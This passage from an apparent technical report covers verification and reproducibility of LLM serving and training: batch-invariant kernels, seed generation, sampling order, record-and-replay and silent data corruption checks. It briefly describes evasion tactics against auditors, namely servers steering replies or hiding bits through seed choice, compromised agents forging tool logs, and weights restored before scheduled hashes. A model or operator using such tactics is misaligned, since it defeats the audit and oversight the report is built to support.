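vLLM's mode passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B. SGLang's Triton kernel passed all the batch tests on that model but almost none that compared prefill with decode. An auditor who tested only different batch sizes would conclude that the server was reproducible, then find mismatches when checking finished replies by prefill.

On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed in every category. vLLM lists Gemma 2 among its tested models but not Gemma 3, so these failures don't contradict its documentation. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. FA3 checks the longest sequence in the batch to determine whether it has to apply that limit. The result also changes how FA3 divides the work, so a long request can change the results of a shorter one in the same batch.

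Another cause of mismatches is in vLLM's Triton kernel. Depending on how the server divides a prompt, the kernel may process a block of tokens that is masked for the current token. This block should not change the running totals, but the kernel can reset one of its scaling values, which changes later rounding. Qin and colleagues stress that such mismatches are not necessarily bugs, because the modes may work as their developers intended.

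They wrote their own inference engine, also called Vosti, to prove that such differences cannot occur. It chooses its kernels once, at startup, based on the model and hardware. If it has no verified kernel for an operation, it stops with an error.

The first part of the proof covers the engine. Its central claim is that every entry in the KV cache has the value the model would compute from the same tokens with an empty cache. The verification tool Verus confirms that each action of the engine, such as scheduling a request or deleting old entries, keeps this true. The logits then depend only on the request's own tokens, assuming the kernels behave as described in the second part of the proof.

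The second part compares two runs of each kernel, such as one with a single request and one with a full batch. For matrix multiplication, it selects one row of the batch and matches it with the same row processed alone. Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, confirms that both runs go through the same blocks in the same order and read equal inputs. Since both running totals start at zero, they stay equal after every block, including the last. For attention, the analysis also proves that any extra blocks leave the totals exactly as they were, which rules out the problem in vLLM's Triton kernel.

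Vosti also passed all 5,488 test comparisons, 784 on each of seven Llama and Gemma models. These tests support the assumptions that the proof does not verify. The proof assumes that the Triton compiler, the GPU and the translation between the proof's two parts work correctly, and that no invalid or infinite numbers appear in attention. It also does not show that the results are right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism.

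Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models. It decodes 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but its prefill is slower, and it is slower overall than SGLang's deterministic modes. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and needed about 65,000 lines of proof, so few operators could write such a proof for their own software. They could much more easily run the four kinds of test on their own model and hardware, with prompt lengths close to the points where the server changes its chunking or attention method.

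### Reproducible training

In the backward pass of training, several tokens can contribute to the same value, and some kernels combine these contributions with atomic additions. Cankaya found atomic additions on some code paths of FlashAttention 3's backward pass and in kernels that calculate weight changes for normalization layers. Recording the batch size cannot make these results repeatable.

The operator has to choose kernels that add in a fixed order. FlashAttention 3 has a deterministic option that makes groups of threads add their results in turn. A common Triton version of FlashAttention avoids atomic additions by recomputing some values, which takes 40% more arithmetic according to Thinking Machines. An auditor who wants to replay training exactly needs such kernels at every step, because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

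Reinforcement learning has a further problem because it usually uses two programs. A sampler such as vLLM generates replies quickly, and a trainer recalculates their probabilities and updates the model to favour replies that earned a high reward. Because the two programs round differently, the trainer learns from replies that a slightly different model produced. Researchers often correct for this by weighting each token based on the ratio of the probabilities that the two programs assign to it.

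Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on maths problems in three ways. In the first run, which had no correction, the reward collapsed partway through and the training loss jumped sharply around step 318. The second run used the correction and went smoothly, although the KL divergence between sampler and trainer stayed around 0.001. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only if they are the same.) In the third run, the sampler and trainer gave bitwise identical results, so the divergence was zero throughout, and training went smoothly without the correction.

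Zhang and colleagues found better results when the sampler and trainer matched exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a sampler that split the model's matrices across four GPUs and a trainer that did not. Tree-based kernels reduced the divergence between the two to zero, and the model solved 73% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary ones. This was one small model on one task, so the gain may not carry over to larger runs.

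Zero divergence means only that the forward passes agree. Two complete training runs can still end with different weights if the trainer's backward pass uses atomic additions.

### Choosing a route

For Llama 3.1 8B on one H200, vLLM's batch-invariant mode is the simplest choice, because it passed all 784 comparisons on that model and GPU type. If the operator can't accept the slowdown, recording every batch's shape is probably the best alternative. The table covers other situations. A server that can't use any of these methods needs a statistical check that tolerates small differences.

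| Situation | Route | Must stay the same | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor re-runs a small sample of a busy server's replies | Record conditions and replay them | GPU model, software, parallelism and logged batch shapes | The auditor has to rebuild each batch, and atomic additions make replay impossible |
| Every reply must be independent of server load | Batch-invariant kernels | GPU model, software and number of GPUs | All requests slow down, and the operator has to test each model |
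| Server and auditor, or sampler and trainer, use different numbers of GPUs | Tree-based kernels with batch-invariant ones | GPU model and software | Further slowdown, no quantized formats |
| Only a few requests need repeatable results | LLM-42 | GPU model, software, number of GPUs and size of the checking pass | No cache reuse between requests, and checks briefly pause the whole server |
| A large offline job in which every reply must be repeatable | *CoRun* | GPU model, software, number of GPUs and number of slots | Very inefficient when few requests are active |
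| A dense Llama or Gemma model on one GPU needs the strongest assurance | Vosti | GPU model, software and verified kernels | Slow prefill, few supported models |
| An auditor needs to replay training | Backward-pass kernels without atomic additions, plus fixed forward-pass conditions | The whole training set-up, including the order of the data | Extra arithmetic or waiting at every step |

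## Controlling seeds, clocks and other outside inputs

Two runs with bitwise identical logits can produce different replies, because the sampler adds random values before it picks a token. An auditor has to recompute those values too, and needs a copy of every other outside input, such as the date in the prompt or a web page that an agent read.

### From a seed to the values for each token

A conventional pseudorandom generator keeps a running state s and updates it at every step:

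s_{n+1} = f(s_n)

To produce value number 1,000, it normally has to compute the 999 before it. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, works this way with a state of about 2.5 KB. Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, in *Parallel Random Numbers* (2011), proposed counter-based generators, which compute any value directly from its position n and a key k:

x_n = b_k(n)

The function b scrambles the counter so that consecutive positions give unrelated values. Philox, one of these generators, turns each 128-bit counter into four 32-bit values and stores only the key and the counter, which take 24 bytes. Thousands of GPU threads can each compute their own values without waiting for the others.

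Replay becomes easier for the same reason. Suppose an auditor wants to check only token 400 of a reply from Llama 3.1 8B. vLLM draws one noise value for each of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a generator with running state must first produce or skip about 51 million values for the 399 earlier tokens. Some conventional generators can jump ahead, but the auditor still has to know exactly how many values the server used, whereas with a counter the token's position is enough.

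Rinberg and colleagues hash the seed together with the token's position, using H(seed ‖ i) for token i. If something goes wrong at token 399, token 400 still gets the right value. For simulations, Salmon and colleagues similarly recommend deriving the key and counter from the program's own data, such as a particle's number. An inference server could use the request's number and the token's position, so the values would not depend on which GPU did the work.

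### Two ways to pick a token

Take three tokens with logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0 at temperature 1. Their probabilities are 49.0%, 44.4% and 6.6%.

The **inverse probability transform**, which Ollama and Hugging Face's Transformers use, lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws one uniform number u. The first token covers 0 to 0.490, the second covers 0.490 to 0.934, and the third covers the rest. A draw of 0.48 therefore gives the first token, and a draw of 0.60 gives the second.

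vLLM uses **Gumbel-max sampling**, which picks the token with the largest z_i + T × g_i. Each noise value g is −ln(−ln u), where u is a uniform random number.

| Token | Logit | Uniform number | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.477 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| Second | 1.9 | 0.494 | 0.35 | 2.25 |
| Third | 0 | 0.295 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The first token wins by 0.05. At any temperature above 2, the same noise would favour the second token.

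Gumbel-max and inverse transform sampling produce the same token frequencies over many draws, but they generally give different replies from the same seed, so the specification has to name the sampler. Rounding can shift the logits slightly. Under Gumbel-max, such a shift can only change the choice to a token whose total of logit and noise was already close to the highest. Under the inverse transform, it moves the boundaries between tokens and can change the choice to the token next to it in the vocabulary, however unlikely that token is.

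A small error in the formula can also make an auditor expect the wrong token. Rinberg and colleagues describe adding the noise to the logarithm of each probability, which selects the same token as adding it to the logits, but their pseudocode adds it to the probability itself. In the example, the pseudocode would give totals of 0.790 for the first token and 0.794 for the second, so an auditor who copied it would wrongly expect the second.

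### The same seed in different libraries

The same seed can produce different random values in different implementations. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, gave the seed 42 to several Python libraries. The first value was 0.639 in Python's random module, 0.375 in NumPy's older interface and 0.882 in PyTorch, although all three use the Mersenne Twister. One reason is that a short seed cannot specify the generator's whole state, so each library expands it in its own way. Copying the full state from the original program made Python's decimal values match that program's, but PyTorch's first value was still 0.882.

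In Bertrand and colleagues' figures, PyTorch's first two integers are the second and fourth in the reference series, which would happen if PyTorch used up two values for each number and kept only part of them. TensorFlow's version of Philox likewise starts with the first and third reference values. Bertrand and colleagues attribute PyTorch's result to fundamental flaws in its implementation, but the generators may well be sound. Even so, an auditor who uses another library will compute the wrong noise.

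PyTorch also uses the Mersenne Twister on a CPU and Philox on a GPU, so an auditor who moves the sampling step to a CPU to save GPU time will get different noise from the same seed. The specification should name the library, its version, the device type and the function that draws the values. Storing the first few values for a known seed would also let both machines check their output at start-up.

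Training also draws random values to shuffle the data, set the starting weights and apply dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. A checkpoint has to include the state or counter of every random number generator, or a resumed run will diverge from one that never stopped. The seed can also affect the trained model. Bertrand and colleagues cite experiments by David Picard in which changing only the seed moved accuracy by almost two percentage points in the worst case.

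### Who picks the seed

A server that can choose the seed freely can steer its replies without a re-run detecting it. If the model would recommend a certain product in 5% of its replies, a server that tries 60 seeds has a 95% chance of finding at least one reply that does. The server can send that reply and log its seed, and a re-run with that seed will reproduce every token. A server could also hide ten bits of a message by choosing which of 1,024 replies to send.

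Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted cryptographic generator to produce the seed and bind it to the request. The server's retries must also be limited and logged, because it could otherwise discard unwanted replies and claim that it had crashed. The simplest rule is probably to reuse the original seed for any retry.

Their paper is inconsistent about customers, however. Its threat model lets outside attackers choose seeds, but a later assumption rules this out. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers set the seed for each request. Whether customers should have this control depends on the threat. A customer who suspects the provider of running a cheaper model has no reason to help it cheat, so letting the customer choose the seed constrains the provider. But if someone is stealing the weights, the customer may be working with the thief, and control of the seed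 could help them.

Where neither side should control the seed, they can produce it together through a gateway that is separate from the inference server:

1. The gateway picks a secret random number and publishes its hash.
2. The customer sends the prompt with a random number of their own.
3. The gateway logs both and hashes them together with its secret number to get the seed.
4. After the reply, the gateway reveals its number, and the customer checks it against the published hash.

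The gateway must commit to its number before it receives the prompt, and the customer must fix the prompt before anyone can know the seed. The gateway could still drop requests with unfavorable seeds, so the log must include unfinished requests. If the customer may be an accomplice, the gateway should skip the last step and reveal its number only to the auditor.

Secrecy also requires a long seed. An outsider with a copy of the weights can compute the logits for a reply once, then try one seed after another without running the model again. Each token that had about an even chance of appearing rules out half of the remaining seeds, so 32 such tokens are enough to find a 32-bit seed among 4.3 billion. If the server numbers its seeds in sequence, the outsider also learns the next ones and could prepare prompts for which the coming random values are useful, such as prompts that produce many near-ties.

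To prevent this, Rinberg and colleagues expand the seed with a secure hash function and a secret key. The choice of generator also matters. Salmon and Moraes warn that the counter-based generators in their library, *Random123*, are unsuitable for security even though they borrow from cryptography. *Randompack* (2026), a C library for random numbers, describes ChaCha20 as a cipher that can also serve as a secure generator. An operator could use a secure hash to derive a new Philox key for each request and leave the GPU's sampler unchanged, but the common version of Philox has a key of only 64 bits, which limits the protection.

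Stronger arrangements limit which random values the server itself can obtain in advance. The hash can include the prompt and all tokens so far, so the server cannot compute the noise for token 400 until it has chosen the first 399. A trusted machine can also keep the key and release the random values one token at a time. If each exchange took 0.2 milliseconds, this would add about 0.1 seconds to a 512-token reply. An auditor can still check the reply in a single pass, because the finished text supplies every input to the hash.

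### How the server and the auditor get out of step

Even with the same seed and library, the server and the auditor can assign different random values to the same token. Rinberg and colleagues give an example from Ollama, which doesn't draw a random number when the top-p filter leaves only one token. An auditor's program that always draws will then be one value ahead for the rest of the reply. Rounding can cause the same problem if the server finds one token left after filtering and the auditor finds two. Tying each random value to the token's position avoids this, because a skipped draw then doesn't affect the values for later tokens.

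If a server used one random number generator for a whole batch, each new request would change the random values that the others receive. vLLM avoids this by giving each seeded request its own generator.

Filters can also change the choice directly. When the server applies a top-k of 2 and a top-p of 0.5 to the three tokens above, the order of the filters determines how many tokens remain. If top-k comes first, it removes the third token and raises the first token's share from 49.0% to 52.5%. That share meets the 0.5 threshold, so top-p keeps only the first token. If top-p comes first, the first token's 49.0% is just below the threshold, so both leading tokens remain.

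Under the inverse transform, removing even an unlikely token can change which token is picked. A draw of 0.50 picks the second token when all three are present. Without the third, the first token covers the line up to 0.525, so the same draw picks the first. Under Gumbel-max, removing a token that would not have been picked doesn't change the result.

Identical settings do not completely remove the problem, because rounding can move a token across a filter's cutoff. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, the verifier's filters excluded 0.04% of the tokens the server had picked, or about one token per five 512-token replies. The auditor's score for such a token is infinite unless the scoring rule caps it.

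**Speculative decoding** is a bigger obstacle. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together in one pass. This often makes decoding 1.5 to 3 times as fast. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues describe, a token can come about in three ways:

- the large model accepts the draft model's proposal
- it rejects the proposal and draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution
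- it accepts all the proposals and draws one extra token

Suppose the draft model gives the three tokens probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5% and proposes the first. The large model gives that token only 49.0%, so it accepts it with probability 0.490 / 0.60, or 82%. If it rejects the token, it draws from the two to which it gives a higher probability than the draft model does, choosing the second 85% of the time and the third 15%. Overall, the tokens still appear with the large model's probabilities, but an auditor who applies the ordinary sampling rule will often expect a different token from the one produced.

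The server therefore has to record which of the three cases applied to each token. This takes two bits per token, or 128 bytes for a 512-token reply. The auditor also needs the draft model's weights. Each random value needs a label for its purpose, because one position may use separate draws for the proposal, the acceptance and the replacement. Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues tested their methods on speculative decoding. Some newer variants of speculative decoding accept any proposal that is likely enough, which gives a dishonest server more room to cheat.

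### Clocks, files and replies from outside

Many other inputs can change a run without appearing in the request. Some chat templates insert the current date, for instance, so the same question becomes a different prompt after midnight. An operator can set such an input to a fixed value or record the value it had.

| Input | How it can change a run | Fixing it | Recording it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Dates in prompts, timeouts, request numbers based on the time | Supply an artificial clock | Log every reading |
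| System entropy | Seeds that a library picks when the request has none | Supply values from a known seed | Log the values |
| Thread scheduling | Which thread reaches shared data first | Run threads in a set order | Log each switch between threads |
| File order | The order of training data, or which of two settings files loads last | Sort every listing | Log the listing |
| Network and tool replies | Search results, web pages and error messages that an agent reads | Use saved copies | Log every reply |

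A model server that only answers requests has few outside inputs. Its operator can log the tokenized prompt, after the template has added the date, along with the seed, sampling settings and batch shapes. An agent's inputs are harder to control because everything it reads affects what it does next.

### Fixing the inputs

*Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) describes DetTrace, which intercepts the system calls of ordinary Linux programs and replaces variable answers, such as the time, with repeatable ones. The result then depends only on the files in the container at the start. The researchers used DetTrace to make the builds of 12,130 Debian software packages reproducible without changing the packages.

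DetTrace's slowdown, like gVisor's, depends on the number of system calls. Software builds took 3.49 times as long on average, while a bioinformatics job that mostly did arithmetic slowed down by less than 2%. DetTrace therefore suits tasks such as preparing training data or building the server image whose hash goes into an attestation report. It cannot be used for live requests, because their content and timing are not in the files present at the start. It also doesn't control the order in which a GPU adds numbers.

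WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs that began in web browsers, gives a program no clock, files or network unless the host supplies them, so the operator decides on each input in advance. A few operations can still give varying results, including some that produce invalid numbers, and version 3.0 of the standard adds a deterministic profile that fixes their results. Jangda, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Not So Fast* that a set of standard benchmarks compiled to WebAssembly ran on average 45% slower than native code in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome. Those browser versions are now old, so the figures give only a rough idea of the slowdown today. WebAssembly is a reasonable choice for small tools that an agent calls, but much less so for a GPU server with a large body of existing code.

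### Recording and replaying

A recorder lets the program use the real clock and network and saves the data they return. rr, an open-source debugging tool that began at Mozilla, does this for Linux programs. It records the results of system calls and runs all threads on one processor core, one at a time. It also counts the branches the program takes, so that during replay it can interrupt a thread at exactly the same point. *Engineering Record and Replay for Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the slowdown on five workloads. Copying files took 1.49 times as long with recording, and compiling software took 7.85 times as long. Much of the compilation slowdown came from using a single core, since compilation normally uses many at once.

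For the same reason, rr would be a poor fit for a busy model server, and it cannot follow what a GPU writes directly into a program's memory. Recording at the boundary of the workload has much less overhead. An agent that makes 40 tool calls with replies of 25 KB each produces only 1 MB of logs.

Temporal, a system for running long multi-step jobs that developers also use for agents, records the result of each outside call in an event history. After a crash, it reruns the job's code and supplies the recorded results instead of repeating the calls. The code between the calls has to be deterministic, and Temporal reports an error if the code's requests don't match the history. "Record and replay" can also have a looser meaning for agents. Feng and colleagues' *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) proposes summarising an agent's past run and using the summary to guide similar tasks, which may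 help the agent but doesn't reproduce the run.

An auditor can replay an agent's run in two ways. The first takes both the model's and the tools' replies from the log, so it tests only the program that connects them. The second checks the model. At each step, the auditor gives the model the logged context, recomputes its reply with the logged seed and compares that reply with the logged one. The auditor should then continue from the logged reply even if the new one differs, because otherwise the agent may request a web page that nobody saved. A replay must never fall back on a live tool call, which could send an email or make a payment a second time.

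The auditor should replay from the broker's own record, because a log that the agent can write to is not reliable evidence of what the agent received. A compromised agent could invent a tool's reply to justify what it did next. These logs may hold customers' data and access tokens, so they need at least as much protection as the prompts.

### Deterministic execution and timing channels

Fixing a program's inputs can also improve isolation, as Aviram, Hu and colleagues proposed in *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* (2010). A program that spies on a neighbour through a shared cache has to measure which of its own operations take longer than others. If the cloud provider forces every job to run deterministically, timing cannot affect a job's results, so the program cannot make that measurement.

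A program without access to the system clock can still build its own timer. One thread counts upwards while another reads from memory, and the count shows how long the read took. Deterministic scheduling prevents this by making the count the same on every run, whatever other workloads on the machine do. With it, the receiving agent in OpenAI's cache experiment would have seen no difference between fast and slow reads.

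The provider has to enforce the rule, since a spy would switch off an optional one. The job also must not receive live messages, because their arrival would act as a clock. Even then, an outsider can see how long the whole job took. If they can distinguish 1,000 durations, each job can leak up to about ten bits. The provider can prevent this leak by releasing results at fixed times, though this delays them.

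Aviram and colleagues' prototype, an operating system for CPUs, ran parallel jobs about as fast as a conventional system when their threads rarely exchanged data. That result may not carry over to GPUs. The method could suit an offline job, such as a verification server that re-runs logged replies overnight. It offers little to a public inference service, because customers can time the replies with their own clocks.

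## Detecting faults and tampering while the workload runs

Even if an operator fixes the order of addition, the seed and every outside input, the result can still be wrong if a chip miscalculates or somebody changes the weights or the program after launch. Launch-time attestation can't detect either problem, so the operator also needs checks that run alongside the computation.

### How often chips miscalculate

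Silent data corruption is rare on any one chip, but large training runs use so many chips that it happens regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days, an average of one every nine days, while it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100 GPUs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts these at 1.4% of the run's unexpected GPU interruptions. Google estimated one event every week or two while it trained Gemini.

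These counts include only the corruption that somebody noticed. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, searched for it systematically by running a detector during ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. They found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. That is one faulty GPU per 300 GPU-years and one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, an incident rate close to Meta's and Google's. An operator with a single H200 will probably never have such a fault, while one with 10,000 GPUs should expect about 33 faulty GPUs a year.

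*LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists hidden silicon defects, ageing circuits and aggressive voltage and frequency settings among the causes of faults. Because chips age, passing a test at installation gives only limited assurance. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced when ByteDance's defective GPUs first failed. Tests before deployment caught 25% of the cases. Another 25% appeared in the first two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year.

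The two ByteDance papers give different figures for how well standard tests detect defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic stress tests miss more than 60% of them, whereas Lei and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds about 70%. The figures probably refer to different tests. Both papers report that a fault may appear only with certain data. Lei and colleagues examined one GPU that miscalculated a matrix multiplication only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When they ran the same small training job on it 50 times, only one run went wrong.

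### What faulty machines do to a model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair ran the same deterministic training code, so any difference in their results came from the faulty hardware. To measure the errors in each attention or feed-forward block separately, the researchers overwrote the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's after every block. In a second experiment they did this only after each training step, and in a third they let the errors accumulate.

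On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values from the forward pass of the attention blocks were wrong, while three machines made no errors in this test. Errors often came in bursts, and some wrong values differed from the correct ones by a factor of more than 1,000. A single flipped bit can cause an error that large. In bf16, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 produces about 1.7 × 10^38, while flipping the last bit produces 0.504. Still, the total error in the gradient, which is used to adjust the weights, never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

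When errors accumulated over 2,500 steps of training an 8-billion-weight model, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine. The training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, stayed nearly identical on all 15 machines, so an operator who watched only the loss would not have noticed the drift.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an already pretrained model, on six sets of questions. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines scored about as well as those from the healthy machine, and their answers differed no more than if the data had been shuffled with a different seed. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on one set, and the model then got every test question wrong. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* likewise finds that the harm depends strongly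 on how stable the training is.

All this evidence comes from training. An inference server has no loss curve to watch, but a single miscalculation there usually affects only one reply.

### Checking a matrix product by its sums

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, which a program can check with much less computation than repeating it would take. If A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

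The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying the row (4, 6) by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The columns of the product must have the same sums, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a faulty chip returns 58 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, which reveals the error.

The same method works for rows. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93. With the faulty entry, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93. The second row and the second column are both too high by 8, so the program can locate the error and correct it.

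Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and one checksum takes about 17 million. The real overhead is larger than this ratio because the GPU has to read the matrices again and launch extra kernels.

Row sums are the better choice for an inference server. During decode, a single request contributes only one input row, so a check based on column sums would repeat the whole multiplication. The weights stay the same, so the server can compute their row sums once, when it loads the model. For each new input row, it needs only 4,096 multiplications to predict the sum of the outputs. The stored sums can also reveal a weight that has changed in memory since loading. If the server computed the sums again from the damaged weights, they would match the damaged result and the check would miss the change.

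Errors that cancel out go undetected. If the chip returned [[27, 14], [35, 58]] in the example, every entry would be wrong but every row and column would have the right sum. A random fault is unlikely to do this, but somebody tampering with the results could arrange it.

### Freivalds' random check

Rusins Freivalds' check, published in 1977, makes such an arrangement much harder. To test whether C equals AB, the program picks a vector r of random 0s and 1s and compares Cr with A(Br), which always match if the product is correct.

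A wrong product passes the check with probability at most 1/2, however the errors are arranged. Let D = C − AB, so the product passes when Dr is zero. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. For any values of the other entries of r, at most one of the two choices for r_j makes entry i of Dr zero. With the cancelling errors above, D is [[8, −8], [−8, 8]], so the product passes when r is (0, 0) or (1, 1) and fails for the other two vectors.

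After k rounds with fresh vectors, the probability that a wrong product passes every time is at most 2^−k. This bound is 3.1% after five rounds and less than one in a million after 20. Each round needs three matrix-vector multiplications, so for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, 20 rounds add about 1.5% to the arithmetic.

The vector must remain unknown until the server has committed to C, because anyone who knows it can choose errors that cancel. The comparison must also run somewhere the attacker cannot change it. The bound assumes exact arithmetic, which GPUs don't use.

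### What rounding hides

Because of rounding, two correct calculations of the same checksum can differ slightly, so the check needs a tolerance. Ma and colleagues compared row sums and raised an alarm if any difference exceeded

k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

where k is the number of terms in each sum, u is the gap between 1 and the next number in the format, and ‖A‖ is the largest row sum of A when all entries count as positive. In the small example, k is 2, ‖A‖ is 7 and ‖B‖ is 15. In the FP32 format, the tolerance is about 0.000025, so even a tiny error shows. In bf16 it is 1.64, so the check would detect a 58 in place of 50 but miss a 51.

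The tolerance grows with the number of terms in each sum. With 4,096 terms, k × u is 0.0005 in FP32 and 32 in bf16. No row of a correct product can add up to more than ‖A‖ × ‖B‖, so a tolerance 32 times that size would allow almost any error. The mathematical bound behind the rule also fails for bf16 at this length. Ma and colleagues still report false alarms on healthy machines in bf16, so they probably used a tighter tolerance there.

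Even in FP32, the check raised frequent alarms on one of the faulty machines and few or none on the others. Ma and colleagues suggest that many errors were too small to detect, or that checking reduced the load on the chip and therefore the number of errors. The errors may also have occurred outside matrix multiplication. Zheng and colleagues found that the GPU's units for complex functions fail more often than its tensor cores, which gives some support to this last explanation. Checksums on matrix products do not cover those functions, the normalization steps or the sampler.

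Lei and colleagues' detector, AEGIS, reduces the problem in two stages. It first computes checksums in the higher precision of the tensor cores' running totals, so it can distinguish smaller errors from rounding. If a checksum doesn't match, AEGIS marks the operation as suspicious, repeats it later while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and compares the two results bit by bit. A false alarm therefore uses a little idle GPU time but doesn't stop the job.

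AEGIS added 0.86% overhead on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. Other methods later found only one more incident in ByteDance's training jobs, although nobody can count the errors that every method missed. AEGIS also uses work that training already repeats, since the backward pass often recomputes parts of the forward pass. An inference server has no backward pass, so it would have to rely on the checksums.

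The bit-by-bit comparison works only if healthy hardware gives the same result every time, so the kernels that let an auditor re-run a reply also help an operator find broken chips. Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. The slowdowns for batch-invariant inference are far larger, probably because batch shapes vary much more during inference than during training.

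### Running the computation twice

Duplicate execution covers every operation, and if the kernels are deterministic, the two results can be compared exactly. But it roughly doubles the computation, so researchers try to repeat only part of the work.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of small models during training. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much weight attention gives each earlier token, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Their method therefore computes queries and keys twice. For the rest of the forward pass, it compares GPUs by how much values grow in selected layers. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradients by a power of two so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a value than to enlarge it.

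The table shows their results on six A100s when each of 813 injected faults corrupted ten values. The final loss increase is relative to a run without faults.

| Method | Added time, Llama 3.2 1B | Added time, Qwen3-0.6B | Final loss increase, Llama | Final loss increase, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 0% | 0.0172 | 0.0230 |
| Checksums in attention (ATTNChecker) | 7.65% | 36.7% | 0.0175 | 0.0210 |
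| Monitoring the size of weight updates | 12.1% | 11.2% | 0.0108 | 0.0139 |
| Detector trained on signals from the run (LLMFT) | 13.5% | 5.62% | 0.0168 | 0.0217 |
| Partial repetition, growth monitoring and scaling | 1.65% | 6.76% | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |

The method that monitors weight updates follows *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). The comparison somewhat favours Xia and colleagues, because they designed both the faults and the method that performed best, and ATTNChecker protects only attention. Their growth monitor missed most small faults. In a separate test with ten corrupted values, it detected 17 of 48 faults on Llama and 7 of 48 on Qwen. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

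Xia and colleagues assume that an error will not recur in the same form when the same GPU immediately repeats the calculation. In ByteDance's jobs, however, every incident that Lei and colleagues found came from a permanent defect. These defects did not produce an error on every run, so repeating the calculation on the same GPU would often still expose them, but repeating it on a second GPU is safer.

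Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare group of machines that repeats another group's work at each training step. With 64 groups, this would add 1.6% to the computation and check each group once every 64 steps. If a defective group makes an error in 1% of its steps, the spare would catch an error after about 6,400 steps on average.

ByteDance's SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues describe, also duplicates work, but it starts only after a crash or a visible anomaly such as a jump in the loss. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data, and compares hashes of the values that pass from one stage of the model to the next. Comparing the hashes adds 3% to the running time for a few steps, on top of the duplicated work. Once SDCHunter has found the faulty stage, training can resume without the affected machines while engineers look for the defective GPU. The system had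 dealt with 40 incidents when the paper appeared.

### Weights that change in memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits with the data, typically eight for every 64 data bits, so the hardware can correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. ECC does not check arithmetic, so if the chip computes 58 instead of 50, the memory stores 58 with valid check bits. The memory in ByteDance's clusters had ECC, and Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as the source of the corruption they studied.

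Researchers have also deliberately caused bit flips in GPU memory that badly damaged a model's accuracy. The first defence is to keep ECC on, as it normally is on data-centre GPUs. The check bits take an eighth more storage, and on cards that keep them in ordinary memory, ECC leaves less room for the model and slows memory access. Giving a sensitive workload its own GPU prevents other tenants from attacking its memory but leaves some capacity idle.

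Hashing the weights again during the run detects weights that software has overwritten. ECC does not, because the new values get valid check bits too. If a GPU hash of Llama 3.1 8B took half a second and the server paused for it every ten minutes, the server would lose less than 0.1% of its time. Altered weights could still affect up to ten minutes of replies. An attacker who knew the schedule could restore the original weights just before each check, so the operator should hash at random times.

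| Check | Error in a matrix product | Weight changed after loading | Error in another operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum or Freivalds, using the current weights | Detected if above the tolerance | Missed | Missed |
| Checksum with sums stored at loading | Detected if above the tolerance | Detected if the effect is above the tolerance | Missed |
| Second run on another GPU with its own copy of the weights | Detected | Detected if it affects the result | Detected |
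| ECC | Missed | Detects one or two flipped bits per group, misses overwriting | Missed |
| Repeated hashing | Missed | Detected at the next hash | Missed |

None of these checks would reveal a wrong temperature if the second run in the third row used the same setting.

### Following the program's path

A program runs one block of instructions and then jumps to another. An intruder who exploits a memory bug can overwrite a function's return address to send the program somewhere else. Control-flow attestation records the jumps and compares them with a map of permitted jumps that the operator prepares from the program's code.

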